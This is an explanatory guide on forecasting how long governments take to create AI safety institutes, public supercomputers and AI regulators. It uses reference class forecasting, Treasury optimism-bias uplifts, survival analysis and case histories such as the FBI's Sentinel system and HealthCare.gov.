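# How quickly governments can set up new AI institutions, public computing and regulators

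## Decide what counts as a working institution

Set-up time is the number of months between a government's public commitment to create a body or facility and the date that body or facility reaches a stated milestone, such as its first published test or its first fine. It became a practical question for AI in November 2023, when the British and American governments announced institutes to study the risks of advanced AI models. Less than a year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it. Over the same period, governments ordered supercomputers for AI researchers, and the European Union passed a law on AI that regulators must enforce. Much writing on AI policy assumes that bodies like these will be working by the time a dangerous model arrives.

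The wait matters more here than it would for a football regulator, because AI systems change a lot while an office is still hiring. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can finish by themselves, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. If a new body takes two years to start work, models would by then handle tasks 8 times as long as on the day of the announcement at the slower pace, or about 34 times as long at the faster one. Neither pace has to continue, and cybersecurity is only one ability among many. Still, tests that officials design in the first month may be too easy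 by the time they have hired people to run them.

### Three kinds of institution

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to bind companies. Araujo and colleagues found this pattern in the British, American and Japanese institutes, which all have technical staff and a narrow remit, and focus on testing. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), British ministers gave their institute three jobs (testing models, doing safety research and passing on information) and ruled out any responsibility for deciding whether models are released.

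Staff at a working safety institute must routinely be able to get hold of a model, ideally before the public does, test it on suitable computers, interpret the result, and get it to a minister or the developer. That takes more than a building and a budget. The AI Security Institute advertises over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, and access to leading models before release. It relies on companies to grant the model access and on other parts of government to build the computers.

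Public compute, the second thing to forecast, is AI computing capacity that a government buys or funds for researchers, public bodies or favoured firms. One example is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the British government announced in September 2023. Such a facility works when a researcher with an approved allocation can log in on an ordinary weekday, submit a job, have it run on the promised number of chips and get help from a person when it crashes. This requires electricity, cooling, operators and a procedure for deciding who gets time. A machine that has passed its supplier's acceptance tests but has no outside users is not yet working.

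An AI regulator applies binding rules to companies. Under the EU AI Act, it has to enforce bans on nine practices, including social scoring and the mass scraping of face images. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The law also covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications. The regulator's staff take in complaints, decide whether the law covers the system in question, demand documents from its maker, reach decisions the maker must obey and defend those decisions in court, so the regulator needs lawyers and investigators as much as engineers. A ban can take effect before any office is able to enforce it, so for a forecaster the date in the statute is weak evidence of when a working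 regulator will exist.

Some bodies belong to two kinds. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, also has a safety unit that resembles the institutes, as Araujo and colleagues note. The office needs two forecasts because its testers could start work well before its enforcers do.

### Seven milestones and who controls them

The life of a new institution offers seven dates that an outsider can usually find and check.

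| Milestone | What happens | Who mostly controls the date |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A minister commits in public to a particular body or facility | Ministers |
| Given a legal basis | A law creates the body, or ministers set it up under powers they already have | Legislature, or ministers alone |
| Funded | Money arrives that the body may spend | Finance ministry and legislature |
| Led | A head takes up the post | Ministers, boards, pay and vetting offices |
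| Staffed | A stated number of people are at work | Hiring and vetting offices |
| First output | A test result, a piece of guidance, or a job run for an outside user | The body, its suppliers, and firms that own the models |
| First use of a binding power | An order or fine that a company must obey | The regulator, then the courts |

The last date that normally applies to safety institutes and computing facilities is their first output, because they have no power over companies. The seventh date applies only to regulators.

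The order in the table is not fixed, and much of the difference between a fast case and a slow one comes from how many steps run at the same time. Legislation is the step that most often delays the others. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (June 2025 edition) requires a British department to have powers in legislation before it establishes a new public body, and most lasting new policies need an act of Parliament before anyone spends money on delivering them. The exceptions cover only projects that last no more than two years in all or cost no more than £2.75 million a year, and even these need the Treasury's consent. A permanent service cannot use the two-year exception to start before its law is passed. In Australia, legislation also adds steps to those in the Department of Finance's *Creating a new government body*.

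Getting a law passed is partly a matter of waiting for parliamentary time. The government committee that plans Britain's legislative programme usually receives about twice as many bids for bills as there are slots in a session, according to the Cabinet Office's guide for officials, *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)* (2024). (An arm's-length body works at some distance from its parent ministry.) A department can sometimes borrow money to prepare early, but only for urgent work, and only once its bill has passed second reading, the first main debate and vote in the House of Commons. Even then, the government may withdraw the bill. In the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013), peers pointed out that the government had just withdrawn a bill to reform the Lords after it had passed second reading.

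Governments can avoid the queue by putting the new team inside an existing department. British ministers may generally do anything with their departments that legislation does not forbid, according to a revision of the same rules (HM Treasury, 2026), though Parliament must still authorise each year's spending. Britain placed its AI institute directly in a ministry. This saves time, but a team without a statute has no statutory powers, so this route can produce a safety institute but not a regulator.

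Governments can recruit an institution's leaders while its law is still being passed. The Cabinet Office guide advises departments to hire a chief executive before the body exists and to carry that person on the department's own payroll. Rail officials went further and convened Great British Railways, the planned state operator, in "shadow form" before its bill had passed. Recruitment starts with the chair, because the chair sits on the panel that picks the other board members. In Britain, a qualified finance chief usually has to be in post before the parent department will hand over money.

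In the United States, late budgets can delay funding for new programmes. When Congress has not passed a budget by 1 October, it usually keeps agencies going with a stopgap law, which normally bars spending on activities that were not funded the year before. *Defense Budget* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that stopgaps covered an average of about 123 days a year between fiscal years 2011 and 2025. At that average, a new programme could not begin until the start of February. GAO's auditors surveyed 74 military purchases of weapons and equipment and received reports of schedule effects for 36. They warn that their sample does not represent all purchases, let alone a small civilian AI office, but the bar on new activities is a standard provision of these laws. In GAO's *Federal Budget*, civilian agencies said that stopgaps slow or pause hiring, although services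 continued without major disruption.

Hiring then takes more time. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, the chief information officer of the US personnel agency, put the average time to fill a federal job at 87 days, against a target of 80. An office can fill fifty jobs at once, but it would normally hire the head first, then the managers, then the staff. Three rounds at the average speed would take nearly nine months. Hiring specialists who need security clearance may well take longer.

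Officials on loan from other departments can shorten the wait for a new institution's first report, because they can write it while permanent recruitment is still going on. Borrowed staff help a computing facility less, because it can't produce anything until it has chips, a building and a power connection. A regulator can face a further delay after it issues an order, because a company can challenge the order in court and a judge may suspend it.

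### One body, one month or forty

In a hypothetical country, the prime minister promises in a January speech to create a Model Safety Authority that will test AI models and can order companies to withdraw them. In month 1 the ministry names an acting director and opens a website, and newspapers report that the authority is running. The finance ministry releases money for a preparatory team in month 5, and twelve borrowed officials publish a first test in month 9. The bill becomes law in month 18. By month 27 sixty of the eighty planned posts are filled, and in month 40 the authority sends its first binding order to a company. The minister can truthfully say the authority took one month to set up, though a lawyer for the company would say it took forty.

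Nobody in this story is lying, but nobody has made a forecast that could turn out wrong until they name a milestone and a start date. The same order took 22 months counted from the day the bill became law, and 46 months counted from a private cabinet decision half a year before the speech. Set-up time here starts at the public commitment because outsiders can date it, but the amount of work already done by then varies. British departments are supposed to obtain approval for a new body before they announce it, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies*. That process had 12 stages when Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office updates guidance on quango creation ahead of Brexit* described it. But the public spending auditor found cases where the decision came before anyone had considered a full business case, as Local Government Lawyer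 reported. The start date is also less clear when a new body has a predecessor. Britain's AI institute, for example, grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced seven months earlier.

Real bodies have the same spread of dates as the invented one. The *Tracker* from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, follows the public bodies that the Labour government has promised since 2024. Ministers planned for one of them, the Local Audit Office, to exist legally by autumn 2026 but to be fully operational only in 2027/28. The tracker lists another, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, as "publicly announced", although the text beneath records that the government established it in July 2025 and that it kept the chair of the committee it replaced.

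Finally, a forecast needs a minimum standard for each milestone, because "staffed" could otherwise describe an office of any size. The American institute had around a dozen staff in 2024, and the British one later had more than 100 technical specialists, so both were staffed in some sense. For first output, a reasonable minimum is a published test with a method and a result, since a strategy document takes little work to produce. For example, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. A forecast for the imaginary authority might then give an even chance of sixty permanent staff and one such published test within 30 months of the January speech.

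### Delay, failure and decline

"It takes about 30 months" mixes up three quantities: the time to reach a milestone for bodies that reach it, the chance of ever reaching it, and the chance that a body that has reached it then shrinks, loses powers or closes.

In an invented example, ten governments each promise a regulator. Seven eventually issue a binding order, after 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 48 and 60 months, and three never do. The median among the seven is 30 months, but only four of the ten governments have a working regulator by then. A planner who reads the median as even odds by month 30 will therefore be too optimistic. If a new government has abolished one of those four regulators in the meantime, the odds are three in ten.

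The three also arrive at different times, and failures are hard to see. Of the 21 bodies with an entry in the Institute for Government's tracker, whose sources run to December 2025, ten had launched (counting the Ethics and Integrity Commission), five were waiting for a bill and six had only been announced. For the eleven that had not launched, we know only the minimum time they will take. Some are late and some will never exist, but for years outsiders cannot tell which. Excluding these eleven would leave mostly the quick ones, several of which were not new. The National Wealth Fund, for example, is an expanded version of an existing state bank.

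New institutions can decline soon after launch. *Why new public bodies fail* (Institute for Government, 2024) describes several cases. Ministers abolished a commission on aircraft noise within three years because politicians, officials and its own leaders never agreed what it was for. The Trade Remedies Authority, which advises on tariffs against unfair imports, lost part of its ability to bind the government two years after launch, when new ministers had less use for it. The UK Health Security Agency faced large cuts in its first year and had trouble recruiting even its board. Britain also had an Industrial Strategy Council from 2018 to 2021 and launched a new one in December 2024. A forecaster who dated only launches would count two successes and miss the first council's closure.

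A forecast needs to define what counts as an institution's decline, just as it defines what counts as setting one up. The British AI institute began in the science ministry, and the government's page for the AI Security Institute now places it in the Cabinet Office. That move would count as decline if the standard were staying in the founding department, but probably not if the standard were having 100 technical staff and access to models before release.

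## Build a forecast from past cases

A forecaster who has chosen a milestone and a start date can estimate the months between them in two ways. The inside view adds up the steps in the new body's own plan. The outside view starts with how long similar bodies took, before considering the plan. Officials mostly take the inside view, which tends to give dates that are too early.

### The planning fallacy

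*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) named the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own project to go faster than similar projects did. Scientists and writers make this mistake even when they remember missing earlier deadlines, and engineers have made it when estimating how long power station repairs would take. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but people also underestimate when they are penalized for it.

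Kahneman and Tversky attribute overly optimistic schedules to arithmetic that people do badly in their heads. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If setting up a new institution takes seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all seven are on time is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Planners who add a few months of slack usually add too few, because they start from the original date and stay close to it.

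In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes making this mistake himself while leading a team that was writing a school textbook in Israel in the 1970s. After about a year, everyone privately estimated how much longer the book would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, though his own estimate had been close to everyone else's. The team carried on, the book took another eight years, and no school used it. Kahneman calls the close match between those eight years and Fox's range a fluke. It seems more telling that Fox knew the record all along but did not use it until somebody asked.

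### Choose a class, find its spread, place the new case

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into reference class forecasting, a routine for public works. The forecaster picks a reference class of past cases similar enough to be informative, works out how their outcomes were spread, and places the new case within that spread.

The class of past cases has to be large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and the obvious class is not always the best one. *The outside view*, an online textbook chapter, reprints an example from a 2003 article by Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo. A manager planning a chemical plant that uses a new process would naturally look at other plants that make the same chemical. Plants that make other chemicals with new processes may be a better guide, because the newness of the process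 may matter more than the product. Similarly, the best comparison for an AI regulator may be other regulators that needed an act of parliament, rather than other AI bodies.

For the second step, the forecaster can collect either how many months each case took or the percentage by which it overran its plan. Kahneman and Tversky recommend percentages where the cases look too different to compare directly. A laboratory and a tax office take different lengths of time to set up, but their planners may be similarly optimistic. Percentages need a dated plan for every case, though, and many new public bodies never publish one.

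In the third step, Flyvbjerg picks a percentile from the spread of past cases. A planner with many projects can use the 50th percentile, since early finishes offset late ones. A planner who must meet the date should use a higher one, and Britain's transport ministry typically used the 80th percentile for large local schemes.

Kahneman and Tversky instead give a formula for how much weight the plan deserves:

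corrected estimate = class average + r × (plan − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions and what happened, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Where no record exists, they suggest asking an expert how often she could tell which of two cases would come out ahead, then doubling that share and subtracting one. If an official could tell 70% of the time which of two new bodies would open first, r is roughly 0.4. Suppose her plan allows 24 months and similar bodies took 40 on average. The corrected estimate is 40 + 0.4 × (24 − 40), or about 34 months. The plan also narrows the range of likely outcomes, but only by about 8%, because the spread is multiplied by √(1 − r²), which is 0.92 here.

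The 2003 article gets this formula backwards. In its example, a studio expects a film to earn $95 million, films in its class average $40 million, and the correlation is 0.6. The article's forecast is $62 million, but the 1977 rule gives $73 million. Under the article's formula, a studio that could predict earnings perfectly would still have to forecast the class average.

### The Treasury's uplifts

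An optimism-bias uplift is a percentage that a forecaster adds to a planned duration or cost to correct for the usual overrun. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, requires officials to add an uplift to planned durations. They should base it on the average error in past forecasts by their own organisation or similar bodies. If they have no such record, they can use the generic figures in the *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*.

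| Project type | Upper uplift to duration | Lower uplift to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development, including IT | 54% | 10% |

These numbers come from a 2002 study of public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. In its slides *Green Book Event levelling up review*, the Treasury promised new and extended values for early 2021. But the official page for HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) lists no update since April 2013, and in June 2026 HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still referred officials to the 2013 version. The 54% figure is therefore still in use, although the projects behind it predate modern cloud computing and AI chips.

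If a government plans to buy and install a computing system in 24 months, the upper uplift of 54% gives a forecast of 37 months. Officials may lower the uplift if they have dealt with known causes of delay, and HM Treasury lists how much each cause contributes. For the duration of equipment projects, poor contractors account for 11% of the overrun and a weak business case for 20%. A government that has hired a proven contractor and fixed half of the weaknesses in its business case can cut the uplift by 21% (11 + 10), from 54% to 43%, which lowers the forecast to 34 months. The evidence for a reduction should be tangible, and somebody independent should check it.

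The upper figure is the average overrun of past projects, not a worst case as its name suggests. It is measured from the outline business case, an intermediate planning stage when officials have already done a fair amount of work. A minister's speech often comes earlier, and HM Treasury warns that earlier estimates may need larger uplifts. The figure also covers only the works themselves, so if the 24 months exclude the wait for a law or a budget, the 37 months do too. The table has no row for hiring inspectors or writing rules, so it is much more useful for forecasting a supercomputer than a regulator.

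### Cases that have not finished

A list of past cases usually includes some that are still under way. This example uses eight invented government testing institutes, and the milestone is each institute's first published test. Five reached it 10, 14, 20, 26 and 38 months after ministers announced them. The other three, announced 12, 24 and 30 months ago, have not reached it yet.

Dropping the three unfinished cases gives a median of 20 months, although two of them have already taken longer than that. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it. Each time a case finishes, the forecaster multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of open cases that did not finish then.

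| Month | Open cases just before | What happens | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | One publishes | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 12 | 7 | One unfinished case leaves the count | 0.875 |
| 14 | 6 | One publishes | 0.875 × 5/6 = 0.729 |
| 20 | 5 | One publishes | 0.729 × 4/5 = 0.583 |
| 24 | 4 | One unfinished case leaves the count | 0.583 |
| 26 | 3 | One publishes | 0.583 × 2/3 = 0.389 |
| 30 | 2 | One unfinished case leaves the count | 0.389 |
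| 38 | 1 | One publishes | 0.389 × 0 = 0 |

The median is the first month in which the share falls to half or less. That is month 26, six months later than the median of the finished cases alone.

The method assumes that an unfinished institute has the same prospects as the others that were still unfinished at its age. This could easily be wrong, for example if the institute is waiting for a bill that ministers have quietly dropped. The median here would not change even then, because four of the eight had published by month 26, whatever happens to the three unfinished ones. The far end of the curve is much less reliable. The share drops to zero in month 38 only because the last institute in the count happened to publish then.

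A cancelled case must be treated differently because it will never finish. Suppose ministers had cancelled the institute that is 24 months old. Just before month 24, four open institutes share the waiting 58.3%, or 14.6% each. The cancellation permanently removes 14.6% and leaves 43.75% waiting. In month 26 one of the remaining three institutes publishes, which raises the published share to 41.7% + 14.6% = 56.3%. In month 38 the last 29.2% follows, and the total stops at 85.4%. The median is still 26 months, but there is no longer a month by which nine in ten such institutes are working.

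A higher failure rate also makes the median time longer. If Fox's successful textbook teams had finished at an even rate between seven and ten years, half of them would have finished within 8.5 years. It would have taken 9.5 years for half of all the teams to finish, because 40% gave up.

### Small classes

AI institutions are so new that few closely similar past cases exist. Planners of fusion power stations face a harder problem, because nobody has built one. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), they combine cases from nuclear fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects, and accept some doubt about whether the risks of those projects apply to fusion.

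Pooling every case is the simplest way to combine classes, but it lets the largest class dominate the result. If five AI institutes had a median of 12 months and thirty other new agencies had a median of 30, pooling would give the institutes little influence, while using them alone would rely heavily on five cases. Statisticians often compromise by giving the small class a weight of n/(n + k), where n is its number of cases and k is the number at which it would count as much as the larger class. The value of k should be high if cases within a class differ a lot and the classes resemble each other. With k = 5, the weight is one half. Averaging the logarithms of the two medians, which suits durations better than averaging the months, then gives the square root of 12 × 30, or about 19 months.

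Data can sometimes help a forecaster decide whether to pool local and foreign cases. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, compared 25 Hong Kong road projects with 863 from 34 countries. The Hong Kong projects overran their schedules by 58% on average, against 38% elsewhere, but with so small a sample the difference could be due to chance. They also took 8.9 years in total, against 5.5, a difference too large to be due to chance. A forecaster in Hong Kong could therefore reasonably use the foreign cases to estimate schedule overruns, but should not use them to estimate total duration.

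### Long tails and three percentiles

Setup times have a long tail on the late side because they can't fall below zero but can reach ten years. Delays also tend to multiply, since a late law holds up the budget, which holds up hiring. A bell curve therefore fits setup times badly. The Hong Kong road overruns averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 103 percentage points. A bell curve with those values would imply that about 6% of the roads were finished before they were started, which is impossible.

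A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, avoids this. It has a long late tail and arises when many small delays multiply together. But it may not be lopsided enough. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the uplift for early time estimates at 26% for the 50th percentile and 75% for the 80th. A lognormal curve through those two points has an average overrun of 36%, well below the actual average of 58%, so a few roads must have run extremely late. Two dozen roads are too few to settle the shape of the tail, but they suggest that forecasters should use a curve at least as lopsided as a lognormal.

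The best-fitting lognormal curve for the eight invented institutes, with the unfinished ones counted as "at least this long", has its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at 12, 24 and 47 months. The Kaplan-Meier table gives 10, 26 and 38. The medians are close, but the fitted curve allows for institutes slower than any so far. The choice of curve matters even more beyond the 90th percentile. The lognormal gives a 0.1% chance of a wait over ten years, while a heavier-tailed curve with the same median and 90th percentile (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, applied to the logarithms) gives 1.5%. HM Treasury warns officials that a 90th percentile often misses rare, extreme outcomes of this kind.

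The report to a minister could then give a 10% chance of a first test by month 12, 50% by month 24 and 90% by month 47, assuming nobody cancels the institute. It should also give the chance of cancellation. If that is 15%, the chance of a test by month 47 falls to 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77%, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until month 27.

### Objections and the track record

Officials often reply that their project is unlike any other, and sometimes they are right. Kahneman and Tversky accept that a few questions, such as when somebody will find a cure for leukaemia, have hardly any useful precedents. But they also point out that a case feels more unusual the more one knows about it, and planners know their own case best. Forecasts should therefore start from similar past cases, and anyone who wants a shorter forecast should bring evidence. In 2004, a Scottish parliamentary committee had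 consultants check the plan for an Edinburgh tram line. The promoters had added 25% to the base cost of £255 million. Flyvbjerg recounts that the consultants applied the standard uplifts and got £357 million for even odds of staying within budget, and £400 million for 80% odds. They found little to justify a smaller uplift. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) later set the general rule that reductions in the uplift should pass a critical test of objectivity.

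The choice of class is a bigger problem because it can decide the result before any calculation. The forecast for the imaginary institute with five close matches could be 12 months or 30, depending on the class, and a forecaster who wants a particular answer can usually find a class that gives it. With plenty of data, an algorithm can choose the class. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes one that compared Amazon with 1,073 other firms. Analysts' most optimistic forecast for Amazon's growth was a rate that only one in five of those firms had reached. There aren't a thousand AI institutes to compare, but with a dozen cases a forecaster can choose the classes and write down the reasons before looking at the durations, then publish the answer from each class. If sensible classes give 12 and 30 months, the forecast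 has to cover both. The forecaster still has to use judgment, but in choosing the classes instead of assessing the plan, and other people can see and dispute that choice.

Publicised cases are also a biased sample, because abandoned bodies are hard to see. A forecaster can correct part of this bias by listing every promise in a source, such as a year's budget speeches or election manifestos, and checking what happened to each one. This is tedious, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the search for valid data as the hardest and slowest part of the method. Others may not be able to check the result. *Peer review of optimism bias research report* says its reviewers could not repeat a British study's calculations because the data were confidential.

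Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, argued that Lovallo and Kahneman had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects approved. In principle an uplift corrects for lies as well as optimism, because it is based on the gap between past plans and past results. But it could stop working if officials learn to shorten their plans to make room for it. A forecast based on the total months past cases took avoids this problem because it doesn't use the plan.

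In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. The evidence since then suggests that it beats an ordinary estimate, but there is little of it. Flyvbjerg cites an experiment in which new students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Those who first had to think about their own and their peers' entrance scores lowered their ratings by 20%, but were still overconfident. *The outside view* reports a 2012 study of private equity investments by Lovallo and others, in which the outside view did better than a few familiar analogies. McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise in which an investment group expected a return of about 50%, more than double what its most similar investments had earned. The exercise shows how far a group's own estimate can be from the record of similar cases, but not which was right.

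The Hong Kong study comes closest to a real test. Flyvbjerg and colleagues took 18 projects, left out each in turn and calculated uplifts from the other 17. The 50th-percentile uplift would have covered the cost of the omitted project in 9 of the 18 cases, and the 80th-percentile uplift in 14, close to the expected 14.4. The uplifts were therefore sufficient about as often as intended, at least for the costs of similar roads in one city. The researchers did not run the same test on durations or compare the results with the engineers' own risk allowances.

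Flyvbjerg and colleagues also report that British transport projects had smaller overruns after the government adopted the method. Some of that is automatic, since a bigger budget is harder to exceed. A British transport official told them that the uplifts had become too high for what projects now cost. None of these studies measured how long it takes to create a public institution. They give decent grounds for distrusting a ministry's own date, but weaker grounds for believing the corrected one is accurate to within a few months.

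## Take base rates from government technology projects

Government technology projects are an obvious first reference class for a new AI institution, because governments have bought technology for decades and auditors have recorded many late deliveries. But most of the data are about money, and forecasting set-up time requires data on how many months projects took.

### Two large datasets

The most quoted figures come from Flyvbjerg and Gardner's 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, which draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects. According to their summary for the Next Big Idea Club, nearly 48% of big projects finished on budget, 8.5% on budget and on time, and 0.5% on budget, on time and with the promised benefits. These results are measured against the projects' initial estimates, according to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023).

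The 8.5% counts only projects that finished both on time and within budget. About 39.5% of projects kept to their budget but were late. The 52% that went over budget could all have been late or all on time, so the total share on time could be anywhere from 8.5% to 60.5%. Staying within budget is a poor sign of punctuality, because fewer than one in five of the projects that managed it also finished on time. The figures don't show how late the others were. The 0.5% is hard to interpret because benefits can take years to appear. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that 24 of 68 American projects expected to save a total of $1.06 billion, but by June 2025 only 11 had saved anything, for a total of $13.5 million.

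The second dataset, from *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers only IT. It contains 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from American federal agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest came from 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached. For 4,677 projects, they could divide the actual cost by the estimate in the final business case.

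The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget. The mean was 1.8 because a few projects went far over. The worst, a small piece of office software budgeted at $1,500, cost $425,000. About 11% of the projects (495) cost at least twice their estimate. Beyond that point the ratios follow a power law, which means that however far over budget a project already is, the chance of its ratio doubling again stays the same. For these projects, the chance of exceeding x times the estimate is (x/2)^−1.3.

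The figures above are for cost. The researchers had schedules for only 962 projects, and the fitted tail for schedules is thinner, with an exponent of −2.3 compared with −1.3 for cost. The two curves imply the following for a project that has already reached twice its estimate.

| Chance that it eventually passes | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the estimate | 59% | 39% |
| 4 times the estimate | 41% | 20% |
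| 10 times the estimate | 12% | 2% |

These curves suggest that a very late project may still be far from finished. A computing project planned for 24 months and still unfinished after 48 has an even chance of needing at least 17 more months and a one in five chance of passing month 96. The evidence is weaker for durations than for cost, though. The researchers' test could not rule out a power law, but that does not confirm one. They also list older studies, each of roughly a hundred projects or fewer, whose average schedule overruns range from 10–15% in one to 100% in another. The 54% that HM Treasury uses for equipment and IT falls in the middle of that range, but this literature offers it little further support.

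### What official records add

Britain publishes yearly ratings of its largest and most difficult public projects. NISTA (2026), the authority that oversees them, counted 189 in March 2026, of which 29 were rated green, 109 amber and 34 red, and 17 were exempt. Each rating is a judgement of how likely a project is to meet its objectives on time and on budget, so it is a forecast and can't serve as a base rate. The official in charge of the project usually supplies the rating, unless NISTA has reviewed or supported the project in the previous six months.

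GAO's *IT Dashboard* (October 2026) compared American auditors' risk assessments of 53 federal IT investments with such ratings from the agencies' chief information officers. The auditors agreed with 27 of the ratings, saw more risk in 24 cases and saw less in two. Agencies had let 21 of the 53 ratings go out of date. A favorable rating from a project's own management is probably only weak evidence that the project is low-risk.

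The outcomes of British projects that left the portfolio are more useful. Of the 42 that left in the last year, 26 had delivered, seven closed early, and most of the others no longer met the criteria for inclusion. So about a fifth of the projects that ended (7 of 33) closed early. This is a rough base rate for cancellation from a single year, and later years will be hard to compare because NISTA cut the portfolio to about 80 projects in April 2026.

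NISTA also puts the average duration of its 22 IT projects at 10.7 years. That is too high an estimate for a project that is just starting, because long projects stay in the portfolio for longer, so any snapshot includes more of them. If a government starts equal numbers of two-year and ten-year projects every year, the average new project takes six years. But at any moment there are five long projects under way for every short one, so the average in the snapshot is 8.7 years. The British IT projects are also very large, at about £1.9 billion each over their lifetimes, or roughly 29 years of the AI Security Institute's budget.

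The best American record of how long government technology projects take covers the replacement of old computer systems. In June 2019 GAO named the ten that federal agencies most needed to replace or modernise. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) records that agencies had finished three by February 2025, 68 months later. They planned to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last. Even if all ten succeed, the median time will be well over 68 months, although the median for the three finished so far must be under that. A 60-year-old Defense Department system is on both the 2019 and 2025 lists and still has no modernisation plan. GAO picked hard cases, and the time is counted from an audit instead of a public commitment, so these figures show how slow replacement can be more than how slow it usually is.

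A wider group of programmes did better. For GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), auditors sent a questionnaire in September 2024 to 24 large Pentagon programmes for business functions such as pay and health records. Seven reported that their schedules had slipped since January 2023, by 3 to 48 months, with a median of 15. Twelve reported higher costs, but only five of those also reported delays, which is another reason not to estimate delays from cost data.

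### The FBI replaces its case files

In June 2001 the FBI hired a contractor to put a web front end on its ageing system for case records. After the September 11 attacks, officials decided to replace the whole system with a new one called Virtual Case File, and expected the first delivery in December 2003. In January 2005 an FBI official said that the contractor had completed a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). The FBI ended the project that March, having devoted three years and $170 million to it. The Justice Department's inspector general thought a successor was unlikely to benefit much from the work.

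According to Justice Department OIG's *Sentinel Audit IV* (2008), the FBI gave Lockheed Martin the contract for the successor, Sentinel, in March 2006, with a total budget of $425 million. The FBI planned to finish all four phases by December 2009. Around that time, FCW's *FBI pushes back completion date for Sentinel file system* (2009) reported that completion had slipped to September 2010. The FBI ordered Lockheed Martin to stop work in July 2010 and took over development that September, promising to finish within a year. The date moved to January 2012, then to May, and all users had the system on 1 July 2012.

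Sentinel took 76 months instead of the planned 45, an overrun of 69%. Adding HM Treasury's 54% uplift to the plan would have given 69 months, or December 2011, a fairly good forecast and far better than the plan. But the uplift applies only if a project finishes. The FBI did not have a modern case system until 133 months after June 2001, and nothing in the first contract's schedule pointed to so long a wait.

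The Justice Department's final figure for Sentinel was $441 million, only 4% over the first estimate. The inspector general found that this figure left out two years of running costs, according to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of the review. With those costs, about $60 million, the overrun would still be only 18%. FBI staff also kept using some older systems that Sentinel was supposed to absorb, so the system working on 1 July 2012 was not the complete one in the original plan.

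### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is a common example of how quickly a government can fix a failed IT project. The American health insurance law of March 2010 required online marketplaces where people could compare and buy policies, and the federal site opened on 1 October 2013. It failed immediately, and most visitors could not complete an application. The administration brought in a new manager and engineers from technology companies, and on 1 December it announced that the site worked for the vast majority of users. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, still lost her job, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite her as an example of how IT projects can ruin careers.

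The repair took two months, but set-up took about 44 months, counting from the passage of the law. The repair team inherited a legal basis, a budget, contractors and a lot of finished code, none of which a new AI institution has on the day a minister announces it.

The law had more or less fixed HealthCare.gov's launch date, so the site opened on schedule even though it didn't work. A dataset that recorded only launch dates would list it as on time. An AI body with a statutory opening day could also open on schedule before it is able to do its job.

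### Problems with the numbers

The IT dataset leaves out cancelled projects, because organisations rarely track their final cost. It would include a project like Sentinel but omit one like Virtual Case File. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that firms willing to share records probably manage projects better than firms that refuse. Both omissions make the figures too optimistic. The British portfolio and GAO's list of old systems are biased the other way, because officials chose those projects for being difficult or urgent.

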